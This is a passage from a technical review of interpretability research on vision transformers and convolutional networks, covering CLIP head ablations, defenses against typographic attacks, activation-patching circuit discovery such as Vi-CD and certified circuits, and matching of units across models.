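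The other problem is that these networks have no text encoder. Balasubramanian and colleagues therefore trained a linear map $f_i$ for each component's contribution $c_i$, so that the mapped contributions add up to a vector that points the same way as CLIP's vector $z_{\text{CLIP}}$ for the same image. The maps minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[1 - \cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\, z_{\text{CLIP}}\Big)\Big] + \lambda \sum_i \lVert f_i^{\top} f_i - I \rVert,$$

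where the second part keeps each map close to a rotation. Without it, a map could stretch a weak feature of a component until it looked like the main one.

The resulting labels are less trustworthy than those for CLIP. DeiT has its own classifier, whose class vectors can serve as a reference for labelling its components. On average, only 18.5% of the ten class names assigned to a component through CLIP also appeared in its reference list. Some mismatches were close in meaning. With a single map for all components, the overlap was lower, at 8%.

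The extension also showed that the concentration of directly usable class evidence in CLIP's last four attention layers is not a general property of ViTs. Balasubramanian and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of whole layers with averages, starting from the last layer and moving towards the first. In CLIP and DINOv2, ImageNet accuracy fell to zero after a few layers had been replaced. In the four models trained on ImageNet, including DINO, it fell gradually and reached zero only after more than half had been replaced, so the earlier layers of these models add a good deal of directly usable evidence about the class. The difference probably depends on the training data, since DINO and DINOv2 both learn without labels but gave different results, although they differ in other ways too.

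Roles were also less distinct. Many components encoded the same feature, especially in the ImageNet models. In Swin and MaxViT, single components responded only weakly to any feature, but combinations of them encoded features well. The researchers therefore gave up assigning roles to heads and scored every component on every feature. The score measures how closely a component's contribution follows the complete image vector along the directions for that feature. For "location", the directions come from words such as "beach", "forest" and "desert".

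They then chose the ten components in each model that scored high for location and low for birds, and replaced their contributions on a cleaned-up version of Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 50.7% to 74.4% in CLIP, from 80.0% to 91.1% in DINO and from 73.3% to 81.5% in DeiT. Swin and MaxViT each gained nearly 4 points, and DINOv2, which started at 96.7%, gained about one point. These tests had no random control, and the random control for CLIP's ViT-L suggests that one could produce a substantial part of such gains. Still, accuracy rose in all six models, including MaxViT, which combines attention with convolution.

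### The nearest counterparts in convolutional networks

ResNet-50 allows a similar sum, but only for its last step. It averages each final channel over 49 positions and then applies a linear classifier, so the score of class $c$ is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{2048}\sum_{p=1}^{49} \frac{1}{49}\, w_{ck}\, a_k(p),$$

where $a_k(p)$ is channel $k$ at position $p$ and $w_{ck}$ is its weight for the class. If a channel has a value of 4.9 at one position and a weight of 2 for "bicycle", that position adds 2 × 4.9/49 = 0.2 to the bicycle score. Adding up the terms at each position gives a heatmap of the evidence for a class, known as a class activation map.

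The ResNet's sum over positions resembles CLIP's sum over tokens, but every position has the same fixed weight of 1/49, whereas an attention head computes new weights for each image. The ResNet's sum also covers only one layer, because a ReLU separates that layer's output from the contributions of earlier blocks. The sum therefore cannot show whether a block in the middle of the network added to the score directly.

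CLIP's ResNets are closer to a ViT, since their attention pooling replaces the fixed weight of 1/49 with the weights of several heads. The little evidence available suggests that these heads specialise less than the ViT's late heads. Bu and Gandelsman ran TextSpan on the pooling heads of a large CLIP ResNet. The top words for one head were "musicians", "motorcycles" and "archery", and for another "salford", "jcpenney" and "chattanooga". This comparison may understate how much the ResNet's heads specialise, because Bu and Gandelsman used a pool of single words, which had also worked less well than full descriptions for the ViT.

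What a contribution means seems to depend more on the channel than on the head. Bu and Gandelsman collected the images with the largest contributions from a channel through one head, and these images resembled the channel's top images but not the head's. The head mostly narrowed the channel's meaning. For example, one channel responded to butterflies in general, and its contribution through head 21 was largest for butterflies on clothing.

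The heads also send the same channel's signal in different directions. When the researchers projected each channel-head pair's varying contribution onto a single direction, ImageNet accuracy stayed at 70.7%. Doing the same for whole channels lowered it to 66.9%. In CLIP's ViTs, by contrast, one direction is nearly enough to represent a whole neuron's contribution.

ViTs and CLIP's ResNet share one odd attention pattern. ViTs often direct much of the class token's attention to a few patches with little content. In CLIP's ResNet, the pooling heads direct much of it to the last image position, whatever the picture shows, so the behaviour does not require a stack of attention layers. Bu and Gandelsman found that fewer than 18 channels strongly influenced this. The ResNet pattern differs, however, in that its location is fixed and they saw no unusually large values there.

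Convolutional networks can also divide labour between parallel parts. Each main layer of InceptionV1 runs several branches on the same input, much as an attention layer runs several heads. The branches use filters of different sizes, and the layer joins their outputs. In *Branch Specialization* (2021), Chelsea Voss, Chris Olah and colleagues reported that related features tend to gather in the same branch, although the training objective doesn't require it.

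Branches resemble heads only to a limited extent, because a branch always processes a fixed-size window around each position, while a head can attend to any position and can attend to different ones in different images. But a comparable ablation is possible, because InceptionV1 averages the joined outputs of its last layer and applies a linear classifier, which makes each class score a sum of one contribution per branch. Researchers could replace one branch's contribution with its average across images, as they did with CLIP's heads, and see which classes the model recognises less accurately. This would show whether the branches in that layer specialise in something that matters for classification.

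### Limiting what attention may pass on

All the tests so far start from a network that was free to use attention as much as it liked. Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, instead trained small ViTs in which attention had a cost. The model, ViT-Tiny, has 12 layers with three heads each, and it learned to classify 100 ImageNet classes. Each head's output for a patch first had to pass through a bottleneck that turned it into a few noisy numbers $z$. The training loss was

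$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \beta \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\Vert\,\mathcal{N}(0,1)\big),$$

where the sum runs over all heads and patches. The distribution $q(z)$ is the noisy message, and $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is a standard bell curve that carries no information. A message costs more the further it departs from that curve. For a single number with the usual spread and a mean of $\mu$, the cost is $\mu^2/2$ nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), so a message with a mean of 2 costs 2 nats. Raising $\beta$ makes attention more expensive.

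A ViT with no attention, in which each patch votes on the class without any information from the others, reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary ViT. The first small amounts of communication between patches improved accuracy the most per nat. About one nat for every ten patches raised accuracy by one to two points, and about one nat per patch raised it by roughly two more. Without attention, the patches of one image often split their votes among the equivalent of more than 50 classes, and they agreed more as attention became less restricted.

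The gap is only nine points, while the losses in CLIP were drastic, partly because the two networks produce their answers differently. Murphy's ViTs average their patches, so each patch can affect the answer without attention. CLIP uses only the class token, which gets information about the image only through attention. So how much a ViT appears to need its heads depends partly on which tokens produce the answer. Murphy's networks could also adapt during training, and removing all attention from a ViT that has already been trained would do far more damage.

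At the highest penalty, only one head remained in use, in the last layer. It seemed to detect whether a patch was part of a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy picked 1,024 random patches, pasted copies of each elsewhere in its image and ran the network again. As the number of copies rose from 4 to 16 to 64, the head's output moved further in the same direction. A head in a slightly less restricted model responded in the same way, but another head in that model showed no consistent response, so pasting does not affect every head this way. Models trained from two other random starts also developed a repetition head.

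This is stronger evidence about what a head does than a list of its top images, because Murphy changed the supposed cause and measured the response. An early convolutional layer could not detect repetition across an image, since each of its positions depends on a small region. But the result comes from tiny networks under unusual constraints. Even with a moderate limit, 14 heads were active and most had no obvious match in the more restricted models, so an ordinary ViT may not have a head that detects only repetition.

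### Typographic attacks in both families

CLIP's convolutional and transformer image encoders are both vulnerable to typographic attacks, in which a written word overrides the pictured object. These attacks were discovered on a ResNet. According to Goh and colleagues, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed the attacks after the team saw that CLIP used text to classify images. Chelsea Voss confirmed that they worked both when CLIP compares the image with captions and when linear classifiers are trained on the network's activations. Since the second method does not need CLIP's text encoder, the weakness must lie at least partly in the image encoder. Voss also found ordinary images in which existing text misled the model.

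Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked for the cause in OpenCLIP ViTs ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG. They wrote a wrong class name on each image and trained two linear classifiers on the class token after every layer, one to predict the object and one to predict the word. Accuracy for the object rose gradually through the network, while accuracy for the word stayed low in the first half and then rose quite suddenly, exceeding 99% by the last layer. Attention steps raised the accuracy of both classifiers, and MLPs tended to lower it.

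To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention went there. For one image, the score is

$$T = \frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t}{\sum_{t} A_t},$$

where $A_t$ is the attention that the class token gives to patch $t$. Attention from the class token to itself does not count. If a head gives 0.3 to the text, 0.2 to other patches and 0.5 to the class token, its score is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In ViT-B, a few heads had far higher scores than the rest, all of them in the second half of the network, and the word became easy to predict only after the first of these heads.

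In the head with the highest score, the class token attended more to itself on images without text, so less information flowed in from the patches. By itself, the amount of attention this head gave to patches was a fairly good detector of added text, and some of the detector's apparent mistakes were photographs with watermarks or copyright notices.

Hufe and colleagues then built a set of heads to remove. They tested heads in order from the highest score down and kept a head in the set if removing it improved accuracy on the attacked images. They stopped when accuracy on clean images had fallen by one percentage point or when ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. To remove a head, they set its contribution to the class token to zero and let the later layers recompute. They left its contribution to the patch tokens unchanged.

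The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. The last column gives accuracy for a simple alternative, in which software finds the text in the image and blurs it.

| Model | Heads removed | Clean images, intact model | Attacked, intact model | Attacked, heads removed | Attacked, text blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4% | 46.9% | 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8% | 51.9% | 72.2% | 75.1% |
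| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7% | 54.1% | 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2% | 46.7% | 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1% | 61.9% | 78.6% | 80.8% |

Blurring is the better defence in every model. It is also a useful yardstick for the ablation, because it shows how much accuracy one can recover by making the word illegible. By that measure, removing eight heads from ViT-B achieves 92% of the possible improvement, while removing 29 from ViT-G achieves only 67%. So a small set of heads carries most of the effect of the word, but not all of it, and the share varies between models. (Hufe and colleagues put the 29 heads in ViT-L at 10% of the total, based on 12 heads per layer. Gandelsman and colleagues list 16 per layer for this model, which would make it about 7.5%.)

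The researchers chose the heads for their effect on this kind of attack, so some improvement was guaranteed. Results on other data are better evidence. On 1,000 attacks written on sticky notes, the same ablation raised ViT-L's accuracy from 54.4% to 71.0%. In a medical version of CLIP, added text lowered accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing a set of heads selected on other skin images raised it to 81.4%.

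Two further results suggest that the heads carry information about written words. Removing them made the models much worse at reading but hardly changed their accuracy on clean photographs. ViT-B's accuracy on a word-recognition test fell from 55.5% to 25.0%. Hufe and colleagues also left the heads in place and changed only how much the class token attended to itself through them. Increasing this attention weakened the attacks, and reducing it strengthened them. Testing a random set of heads would have been a useful control here too, but random damage would be unlikely to produce this combination of effects.

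The ablation blocks the word's route to the class token but leaves the word in the network. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that models that pass CLIP's patch tokens to a language model could still detect it. The experiments therefore show how the word reaches the output, but not how the ViT recognises letters.

### Is a shared weakness evidence of a shared mechanism?

It is weak evidence, because the shared training alone could explain the vulnerability. Words in a photograph, such as those on a book cover or a shop sign, often appear in its caption, so any network that learns to match images with captions can benefit from reading them, whatever its architecture. Hufe and colleagues report a consistent result: a medical CLIP model for X-rays encoded written words more strongly than one for skin images. They suggest that the letters printed on many X-rays may be the reason.

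The ViT's mechanism also cannot exist in the same form in a CLIP ResNet. In the ViT, heads in many layers of the second half move information about the word to the class token, and later layers can process it further. The ResNet has no attention heads before its final pooling layer, so its convolutions must do nearly all of the word recognition. They may also combine the word with the object before any attention is applied. The Spider-Man neuron, for example, is a channel that responds to both spiders and the word "spider". Written text could mislead a ResNet by activating the same channels as the object it names.

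Both encoders might still share a more abstract step, in which a few heads collect information from the written region and pass it to the output. Researchers could test this on the ResNet with the methods already described, by adding text to images, finding the pooling heads that attend to it, and replacing those heads' contributions with averages. They would need to keep the text away from the last image position, which attracts attention even without text. If a few heads carried most of the attack, the two encoders would at least deliver the word to the output in the same way. If the attack kept working until researchers removed particular channels across all heads, the ResNet would have the same weakness for a different reason.

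Comparing how vulnerable the two families are would help separate the effects of architecture from those of training, but it would not settle this, since different mechanisms can cause equal damage. Hufe and colleagues tested only ViTs, and the work that discovered the attacks concerned a ResNet, so their results cannot be compared directly. The fairest test would use OpenAI's original ResNets and ViTs, which were trained on the same captions, on a common set of attacks such as SCAM, a 2025 benchmark of real-world typographic attacks. It should also measure how well each encoder reads, because an encoder may resist an attack only because it cannot read the word.

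## Does activation patching recover circuits in vision transformers?

Hufe and colleagues found which heads move information about written words to CLIP's class token, but not which earlier components supply those heads with it. A circuit should include these connections. Researchers have begun to look for them in ViTs by activation patching, using methods from work on language models rather than from the study of InceptionV1.

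### Two ways to draw a circuit

In InceptionV1's curve circuit, the connections between channels are weights, which are the same for every image. In a transformer circuit, the components are usually whole attention heads and MLPs. Each adds its output to the residual stream, which later components take as input, so there is a connection, or edge, from each component to all later ones. Researchers use patching to find which of these edges matter for a particular behaviour.

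A transformer circuit is much coarser than a convolutional one. An edge from a head in layer 3 to the MLP in layer 7 shows that the head passes something to the MLP that affects the output, but it doesn't show what is passed or what the MLP's thousands of neurons do with it.

Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, looked for edges in ViTs with Vi-CD (Visual Circuit Discovery). They contrast it with earlier automatic methods for image networks, which select units. One of these, *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram and colleagues, 2024), finds the units for a concept from functional connectivity, roughly how activations in one layer depend on those in another. The residual replacement model does have edges, but it estimates their importance from gradients, whereas Vi-CD tests edges one at a time.

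### Image pairs that line up

A researcher can make a pair of texts for patching by swapping "Colosseum" for "Louvre" and leaving the other words in place, but an image has no single token for a ball. A ball 40 pixels wide spans three or four 16-pixel patches, depending on where it falls, and the patches at its edge also contain grass. If the second photograph shows the ball half a patch further left, copying a token from one run to the other moves the wrong part of the ball. Removing the ball is no easier, because something has to fill the hole, and black squares cause the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found.

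Żukowska and colleagues used ForAug, a dataset in which software has cut the main object out of ImageNet photographs and a generative model has filled the gap with plausible scenery. Each pair of images has the same background in the same patches, which keeps background cues out of the circuit. If a ViT recognises zebras partly by the savanna, the savanna is in both images, so the edges that carry this cue don't affect the result. The researchers regard this as an advantage because they want the pathway for the object, but the resulting zebra circuit can leave out part of how the model recognises zebras.

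Other researchers avoid the alignment problem by drawing simple shapes that fit exactly into the patches. That makes patching precise, but the images look nothing like photographs.

### Finding the edges for one class

Vi-CD works as follows:

1. Draw the graph. The nodes are the attention heads, the MLPs, the input and the output. To save time, all heads in a layer share one set of incoming edges, while each keeps its own outgoing edges. With 12 layers of 12 heads, this leaves about 2,000 edges instead of nearly 12,000.
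2. Take 128 photographs of the class that the model classifies correctly, together with their inpainted versions.
3. Run the model on both versions and store what each component adds to the residual stream.
4. Choose an edge, replace what it carries with the value from the inpainted image, and measure the change in the score of the target class. If the change is below a threshold, leave the edge out of the circuit from then on. Then test the next edge.

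At any stage, the input to component $v$ is

$$\mathrm{in}_v = \sum_{u}\big(i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x)\big),$$

where $r_u(x)$ is what component $u$ adds on the photograph $x$, and $r_u(\tilde x)$ is what it adds on the inpainted image. The indicator $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge is still in the circuit and 0 if not.

Suppose an MLP receives contributions of 4, 1 and 2 from three heads on the photograph, and 1, 1 and 0 on the inpainted image (single numbers here stand for vectors). If only the first edge is in the circuit, the MLP receives 4 + 1 + 0 = 5, compared with 7 on the photograph and 2 on the inpainted image. Leaving out the second edge doesn't change the MLP's input because that edge carries a value of 1 on both images.

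Edges outside the circuit therefore stay active and carry their inpainted values. A circuit with 10% of the edges contains the connections whose values have to change for the model to treat an empty savanna as one with a zebra, but it cannot recognise zebras by itself.

### How much behaviour the circuits preserve

Żukowska and colleagues measured faithfulness as the model's accuracy on images of the target class when only the circuit's edges carry their values from the image. In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet labels, accuracy was nearly perfect with about 200 edges, fewer than 10% of the total. The circuits for OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 were also small and faithful.

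They compared Vi-CD with two faster methods. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing an edge from a gradient,

$$\Delta m \approx \big(r_u(\tilde x) - r_u(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \mathrm{in}_v},$$

where $m$ is the class score. This takes a few runs for all edges together. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two inputs, much as CODEC does for units. EAP was hardly better than removing edges at random. EAP-IG was better, but it needed about ten times as many edges as Vi-CD for similar accuracy, and using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference.

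*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, which introduced EAP, reported the opposite ranking in language models. Vi-CD adapts the automated circuit discovery method that EAP outperformed there. Vi-CD may do better here because it tests each edge with the earlier removals still in place, so it can detect when one edge can compensate for the loss of another. EAP scores every edge as if all the others were intact. However, Vi-CD has to patch each edge at least once, which would be slow in the largest models.

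The paper lists pruning thresholds for only 20 ImageNet classes, nine of them dog breeds, so its evidence is narrower than its references to circuits for each class suggest.

The faithfulness measure also uses only images of the target class, so a circuit that made the model answer "zebra" to every image would score 100%. Żukowska and colleagues have some evidence that their circuits don't do this, because merging the circuits for two classes produced one that could tell the classes apart without further training. But when they searched directly for circuits that separate two classes, most of the edges appeared in the circuits for both. Pooling many runs per class inflates this overlap somewhat, but a good part of a "zebra circuit" probably passes on information about whatever object is in the picture.

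### Would other photographs give the same circuit?

To test this, Żukowska and colleagues ran Vi-CD 20 times per class, each time on a different sample of 128 photographs. They measured the overlap between two circuits $A$ and $B$ with the Jaccard similarity,

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

Two circuits of 200 edges each that share 150 edges have a similarity of 150/250 = 0.6. Circuits for the same class scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Overlap increased with the number of photographs, and edges that start at attention heads were the least stable. Related classes also had similar circuits. The circuits for two corgi breeds were much more similar to each other than to the circuit for revolvers, which was most similar to the circuits for rifles.

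The researchers think the differences between runs reflect real redundancy in the model. Pruning edges one at a time would make a redundant model yield different circuits on different runs. If either of two edges is enough, the method can drop the first without harm but then has to keep the second. A slightly different set of photographs might lead it to keep the first instead. A single Vi-CD circuit is therefore better understood as one sufficient circuit than as the only one.

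Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, developed a way to keep only the stable parts. They delete each image from the dataset with a probability of 60%, run any circuit-finding method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. A component enters the certified circuit only if they can be confident that the method would select it more than 95% of the time. They prove that such a component stays in the certified circuit, with 99.9% confidence, after up to

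$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

additions, deletions or replacements of images, where $p$ is the deletion probability and $\tau$ the required share of runs. With $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, the fraction is 1.17, which rounds down to 1. In the main image experiments, the guarantee thus covers a change to a single image. Larger datasets allow stronger guarantees, up to 59 changes.

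Anani and colleagues tested ResNet-50, ResNet-101, ViT-B/16 and the language model GPT-2 Small. In the image networks, their circuits consist of units, and they set all units outside the circuit to zero. They report that certified circuits outperformed ordinary ones in both the ResNets and the ViT, so selecting stable units seems to help in both types of network.

The detailed figures for ResNet-101 need some care. Here "accuracy" means accuracy on images of the class for which the researchers built the circuit:

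| Images | Whole network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that often fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

A circuit is unlikely to recognise difficult photographs so much better than the whole network. Its higher score probably arises because choosing the circuit for the correct class already supplies the answer, since a network left with only its crocodile units can predict little else. As with Vi-CD, a fair test would also measure how often the crocodile circuit predicts "crocodile" for pictures of other things.

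Both ordinary and certified circuits have this advantage, so the difference between them is still informative. On ImageNet, the certified circuits were also smaller, with 34% of the channels instead of 70%. In the circuit for digital watches, the units that certification removed responded mostly to hands and wrists. When the researchers rebuilt the circuits from other datasets of the same classes, the certified ones usually overlapped more with their originals than the ordinary ones did.

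### Using a circuit to block typographic attacks

If a circuit is responsible for a behaviour, intervening on it should change that behaviour and little else. Żukowska and colleagues tested this with typographic attacks on OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32. They paired each original photograph with a copy that had a misleading word pasted onto it, so the two images lined up perfectly without inpainting.

After finding the edges that carried the attack, they computed a direction $v$ for each component and patch from the average difference between the two versions. Then they removed this direction from the activation $h$:

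$$h \to h - \alpha\,\max(0, c)\,v, \qquad c = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}.$$

If $v$ is (1, 0) and $\alpha$ is 1, an activation of (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). An activation of (−3, 2) stays the same because its component along the attack direction $v$ is negative.

The results are averages over 13 words that had worked well as attacks:

| Added text | Attack success | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
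|---|---|---|---|
| One large word | 39.1% → 2.8% | 34.7% → 50.0% | 57.0% → 55.8% |
| Many small words | 39.4% → 1.6% | 34.7% → 49.1% | 57.1% → 55.7% |
| Words along the border | 39.5% → 3.1% | 34.4% → 45.0% | 57.1% → 49.9% |

The researchers set $\alpha$ high enough to cut the attacks' success by 90%, so the large drop in the first column of results partly reflects that choice. The main finding is that the model lost little accuracy on clean images, at least in the first two rows. Steering the same number of edges outside the circuit stopped the attacks only after accuracy had fallen badly.

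Steering only edges into early layers also worked. This seems to conflict with Dyslexify, where the heads that attend to text were in the second half of the network. Both findings can be true if the patch tokens already contain the word in early layers and the later heads move it to the class token.

In a second test, the circuits had a less impressive advantage over the control. The RoCOCO benchmark inserts words for weapons into captions and records how often a model wrongly picks such a caption for a harmless image. Steering with the circuits for three kinds of gun lowered this rate from 11.7% to about 5%. Steering random edges lowered it to about 9%, so roughly 40% of the improvement did not depend on finding the right circuit.

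### Patching shapes that fit the grid

Vi-CD replaces a component's contribution at all tokens at once, so it shows which components exchange information but not where in the image that information is. Two studies using artificial shapes patched individual tokens instead.

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) trained ViTs to judge whether two objects have the same shape and colour. Each object filled one patch or exactly four. In the first half of the CLIP model, each object's tokens attended mainly to other tokens of the same object. Around layer 6, they attended most to the other object.

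This pattern suggests that the model first represents each object and then compares them. To test this, the researchers searched an object's tokens for a set of directions that holds only its colour. In an image of a red square and a blue square, which the model classifies as "different", they replaced the colour information in the blue square's tokens with red from another run. The model's output changed to "same". The intervention also worked for shape. A control experiment supported the interpretation, which needed checking because a search for directions that make an intervention succeed can find some that the model does not normally use.

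The intervention worked only in early layers. From layer 5 on, it did no better than chance, presumably because the model had already compared the objects.

In a harder task, the model saw two pairs of objects and had to decide whether both pairs had the same relation, for example both mismatched. Lepori and colleagues trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read the result of comparing a pair, "same" or "different", from that pair's tokens. The probe's accuracy peaked at layer 5 and stayed high afterwards. Adding its "different" direction to a matching pair changed the model's answer at layer 5, but not reliably in deeper layers. The probe could still read the judgement in those layers, although the model no longer depended on it at those tokens.

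The ViTs pretrained with CLIP or DINOv2 had the two stages, but a DINO model on the harder task and a ViT without pretraining did not. A circuit found in one ViT may therefore be absent from another with the same architecture.

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) mainly studied the difference between information that can be decoded from a model and information the model uses. They trained a ViT-B/32 to count black squares and rectangles that fitted the patch grid. They then patched activations between an image with objects A and B, for which the model answered 2, and a copy without B, for which it answered 1.

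- Copying B's tokens into the image without B changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers.
- Copying A's token from the two-object run into the one-object run also changed the answer to 2, this time in the middle layers. A was present in both images, so the token must have carried something about the rest of the image.
- Copying the class token changed the answer only in the last layers.

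The probing results were nearly the reverse of the patching results. In the middle layers, probes could not accurately decode the count from an object's token, although patching that token changed the answer. In the last layers, they decoded it with over 90% accuracy, but patching the token had no effect. Probes could decode the count from the class token by the middle layers, well before patching that token changed the answer.

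Huang and Chang suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens to the class token. If so, later heads would overwrite a count copied into the class token too early. Information still in the object tokens after the last layer cannot affect the answer, because the classifier reads only the class token.

The middle-layer tokens did not simply contain the total. When the researchers copied the rectangle's token from a three-object image into an image with only the rectangle, the answer rose from 1 to 2 and never to 3. They report the same general patterns in 20 image pairs, all with one trained model.

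Copying the tokens of a dog's head from one photograph to another carries the same risk, because those tokens may also hold information about how many dogs are in the first.

### Do concrete features lead to abstract ones?

In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied how a ViT gets from pixels to an abstract concept such as "angry". They suspected that it relies on metonymy, where something concrete, such as fire, stands for the concept. To test this, they collected icons for 1,355 abstract words and analysed OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 and DINOv2.

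Their circuits consist of features from transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but instead of reproducing its input, it computes an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can therefore stand in for the MLP when researchers trace features from layer to layer. The strength of an edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are their activations. Starting from the score for "angry", the researchers divided the credit among the features that had raised it, then among the features that had raised those, and so on back to the input.

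Colours and simple shapes received most of the attribution throughout the network, but the share for objects, text and abstract features grew in deeper layers. CLIP processed icons that consisted mainly of written words through a different pathway, from simple shapes to text features. This pathway was much weaker in DINOv2, which was trained without captions.

Three people judged each of 300 strong links between a concrete and an abstract concept to check whether the links made sense. Of the links on which a majority agreed, 74.6% had a specific relation to the target, such as fire to anger, compared with 22.9% of mismatched pairs. The judges classified 45.6% as metonymic.

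The intervention added random noise to the features on the strongest paths. Fairly strong noise on the paths that account for half of the total credit reduced the probability of the right concept about sevenfold, while a matched random control had a far smaller effect. The features on these paths therefore matter, but the test doesn't show that "fire" is the right description of any of them. A feature for red, pointed shapes would give the same result. Patching between an angry face with flames and the same face without them would be a more specific test, and icons are simple enough to edit this way.

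The transcoders also use up to 1,024 features at a time to produce an output of only 768 numbers. That is not very sparse, and other sets of features might reconstruct the same output about as well.

### The same patching on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16

None of the edge-level studies includes a convolutional network. The closest to a direct comparison is *Inference Dynamics* (Wang and Lu, 2026), which patches locations instead of components. Wang and Lu ran the same experiment on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16, both pretrained on ImageNet and then trained further on the same data. They used Waterbirds and a similar dataset, UrbanCars, in which both the background and an extra object can mislead the model.

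Both datasets consist of composites, so the researchers could remove or replace a cue and leave everything else in position. They ran the network on both versions. At one layer, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the version without the cue:

$$\tilde h = (1 - M)\,h^{+} + M\,h^{-},$$

where $h^{+}$ comes from the original image, $h^{-}$ from the image without the cue, and $M$ is 1 at the cue's location and 0 elsewhere. In the ResNet, $M$ selects positions on the grid. In the ViT it selects patch tokens and leaves the class token alone.

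They then measured how much of the cue's effect the patch had undone, which they call withdrawability:

$$W = \frac{z(x) - z_{\text{patched}}}{z(x) - z(x^{-})}.$$

Here $z$ is the score of the predicted class and $x^{-}$ is the image without the cue. If the score is 10 with the cue, 6 without it and 7 after patching, $W$ is (10 − 7)/(10 − 6) = 0.75.

In both networks, $W$ was high in early layers and then fell. Wang and Lu call the point after which it stays low "lock-in". They also measured how much of the difference between the two runs remained at the cue's location, and this share usually began to shrink before $W$ did.

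| | ResNet-50, Waterbirds | ViT-B/16, Waterbirds | ResNet-50, UrbanCars | ViT-B/16, UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cue spreads before $W$ falls | 84.7% | 88.5% | 79.6% | 82.9% |
| Stable lock-in | 90.8% | 93.1% | 86.2% | 89.4% |
| Median depth of lock-in, as a share of the network | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

The two networks look very similar. Lock-in came slightly earlier in the ViT, but it varied so much between images that the two networks' ranges overlap widely.

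The paper's subtitle, *Image Classifiers Keep Using Visual Cues After They Are Removed*, overstates the result. The classifiers had already processed the cue before the patch, and its effect had spread to places the patch did not touch, so they were not using a cue that had disappeared from the image. Wang and Lu state this narrower conclusion in the text.

Some of the ViT's lock-in follows from its design, since patch tokens cannot affect the answer after the last attention step. In ResNet-50, every position still affects the answer, even after the last block. The cue in Waterbirds is the background, which fills much of the image, so replacing the background positions changes much of what the classifier receives. It is therefore more surprising that this replacement undoes so little of the cue's effect late in the ResNet. This suggests that the positions on the bird carry a good deal of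 information about the background.

Similar relative depths don't necessarily mean similar stages of processing either. In Raghu and colleagues' largest ViTs, the lower quarter matched the lower half of ResNet-50. If that also held for this pair, the ViT would keep a cue's influence tied to the cue's location until a later stage of processing than the ResNet does.

Vi-CD would be harder to repeat on ResNet-50 because that network applies a ReLU after every addition. Within each stage of ConvNeXt, however, researchers could draw the same kind of graph, use the same inpainted photographs and compare how many edges are needed for a class.

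## Do the two families share mechanisms?

A ResNet and a ViT can have the same features, and even the same weakness to written words, without computing anything in the same way. Several teams have looked more directly for parts that different networks share. Their evidence forms a rough ladder:

1. Similar activations. For example, a channel in ResNet-50 and an MLP neuron in ViT-B/16 are both active on dogs' ears.
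2. Similar effects when ablated. Deleting either unit makes its network worse at recognising the same breeds.
3. Interchangeable parts. The ViT still works when it receives the ResNet's ear signal in place of its own.

Similar activations are the weakest evidence of a shared mechanism, as Olah and colleagues showed with their example of detectors for fur and for dog bodies. Parts that can be swapped between the networks are much better evidence, but they could still produce the same signal by different steps. For example, a ResNet might detect a curve by combining filters across several layers, while a ViT detects it directly from the pixels of one patch.

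### Units that respond to the same things

Amil Dravid, Yossi Gandelsman and colleagues searched for matching units in *Rosetta Neurons* (2023). They used three ResNet-50s (one trained on labels, one with DINO and one from CLIP) and two ViTs (one trained with DINO and one as a masked autoencoder). They also used three image generators, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, which turn a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into a picture. The matching goes through a generator:

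1. Generate 1,600 images and run each one through a recognition network. Record every unit's activation map in both networks, after the ReLU or GELU.
2. Enlarge the smaller of any two maps so that their positions line up.
3. Compute the correlation between every generator unit $j$ and every recognition unit $k$ over all images $i$ and positions $x$,

$$r_{jk} = \frac{\sum_{i,x}(g_{i,x}^{j} - \bar g^{j})(d_{i,x}^{k} - \bar d^{k})}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,x}(g_{i,x}^{j} - \bar g^{j})^2\;\sum_{i,x}(d_{i,x}^{k} - \bar d^{k})^2}}.$$

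4. Keep a pair only if each unit is among the other's five closest matches.
5. Repeat this for the other recognition networks and keep the generator units that have a match in all of them.

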